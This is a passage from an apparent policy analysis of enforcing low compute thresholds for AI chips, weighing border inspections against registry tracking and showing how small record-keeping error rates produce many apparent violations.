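Border inspections therefore become much less useful as the threshold falls. Even if officers searched half of all bags, three couriers would all get through one time in eight.

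Tracking is less affected by small quantities, because the registry can show that 16 accelerators are missing as easily as it can show that 10,000 are. But officials then have to find them, and although Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking manageable, they say nobody can reliably detect 16 accelerators in an office.

A low threshold also requires nearly perfect records. If 3 million new accelerators entered the registry in a year and officials could not account for one in 1,000, 3,000 would be missing. If each were as powerful as an H100, that would be less than a third of the number needed for a violation at a threshold of 10,000 H100s, but enough for 187 violations at a threshold of 16. Most of the 3,000 might be clerical errors or scrapped parts, but officials would have to check them all.
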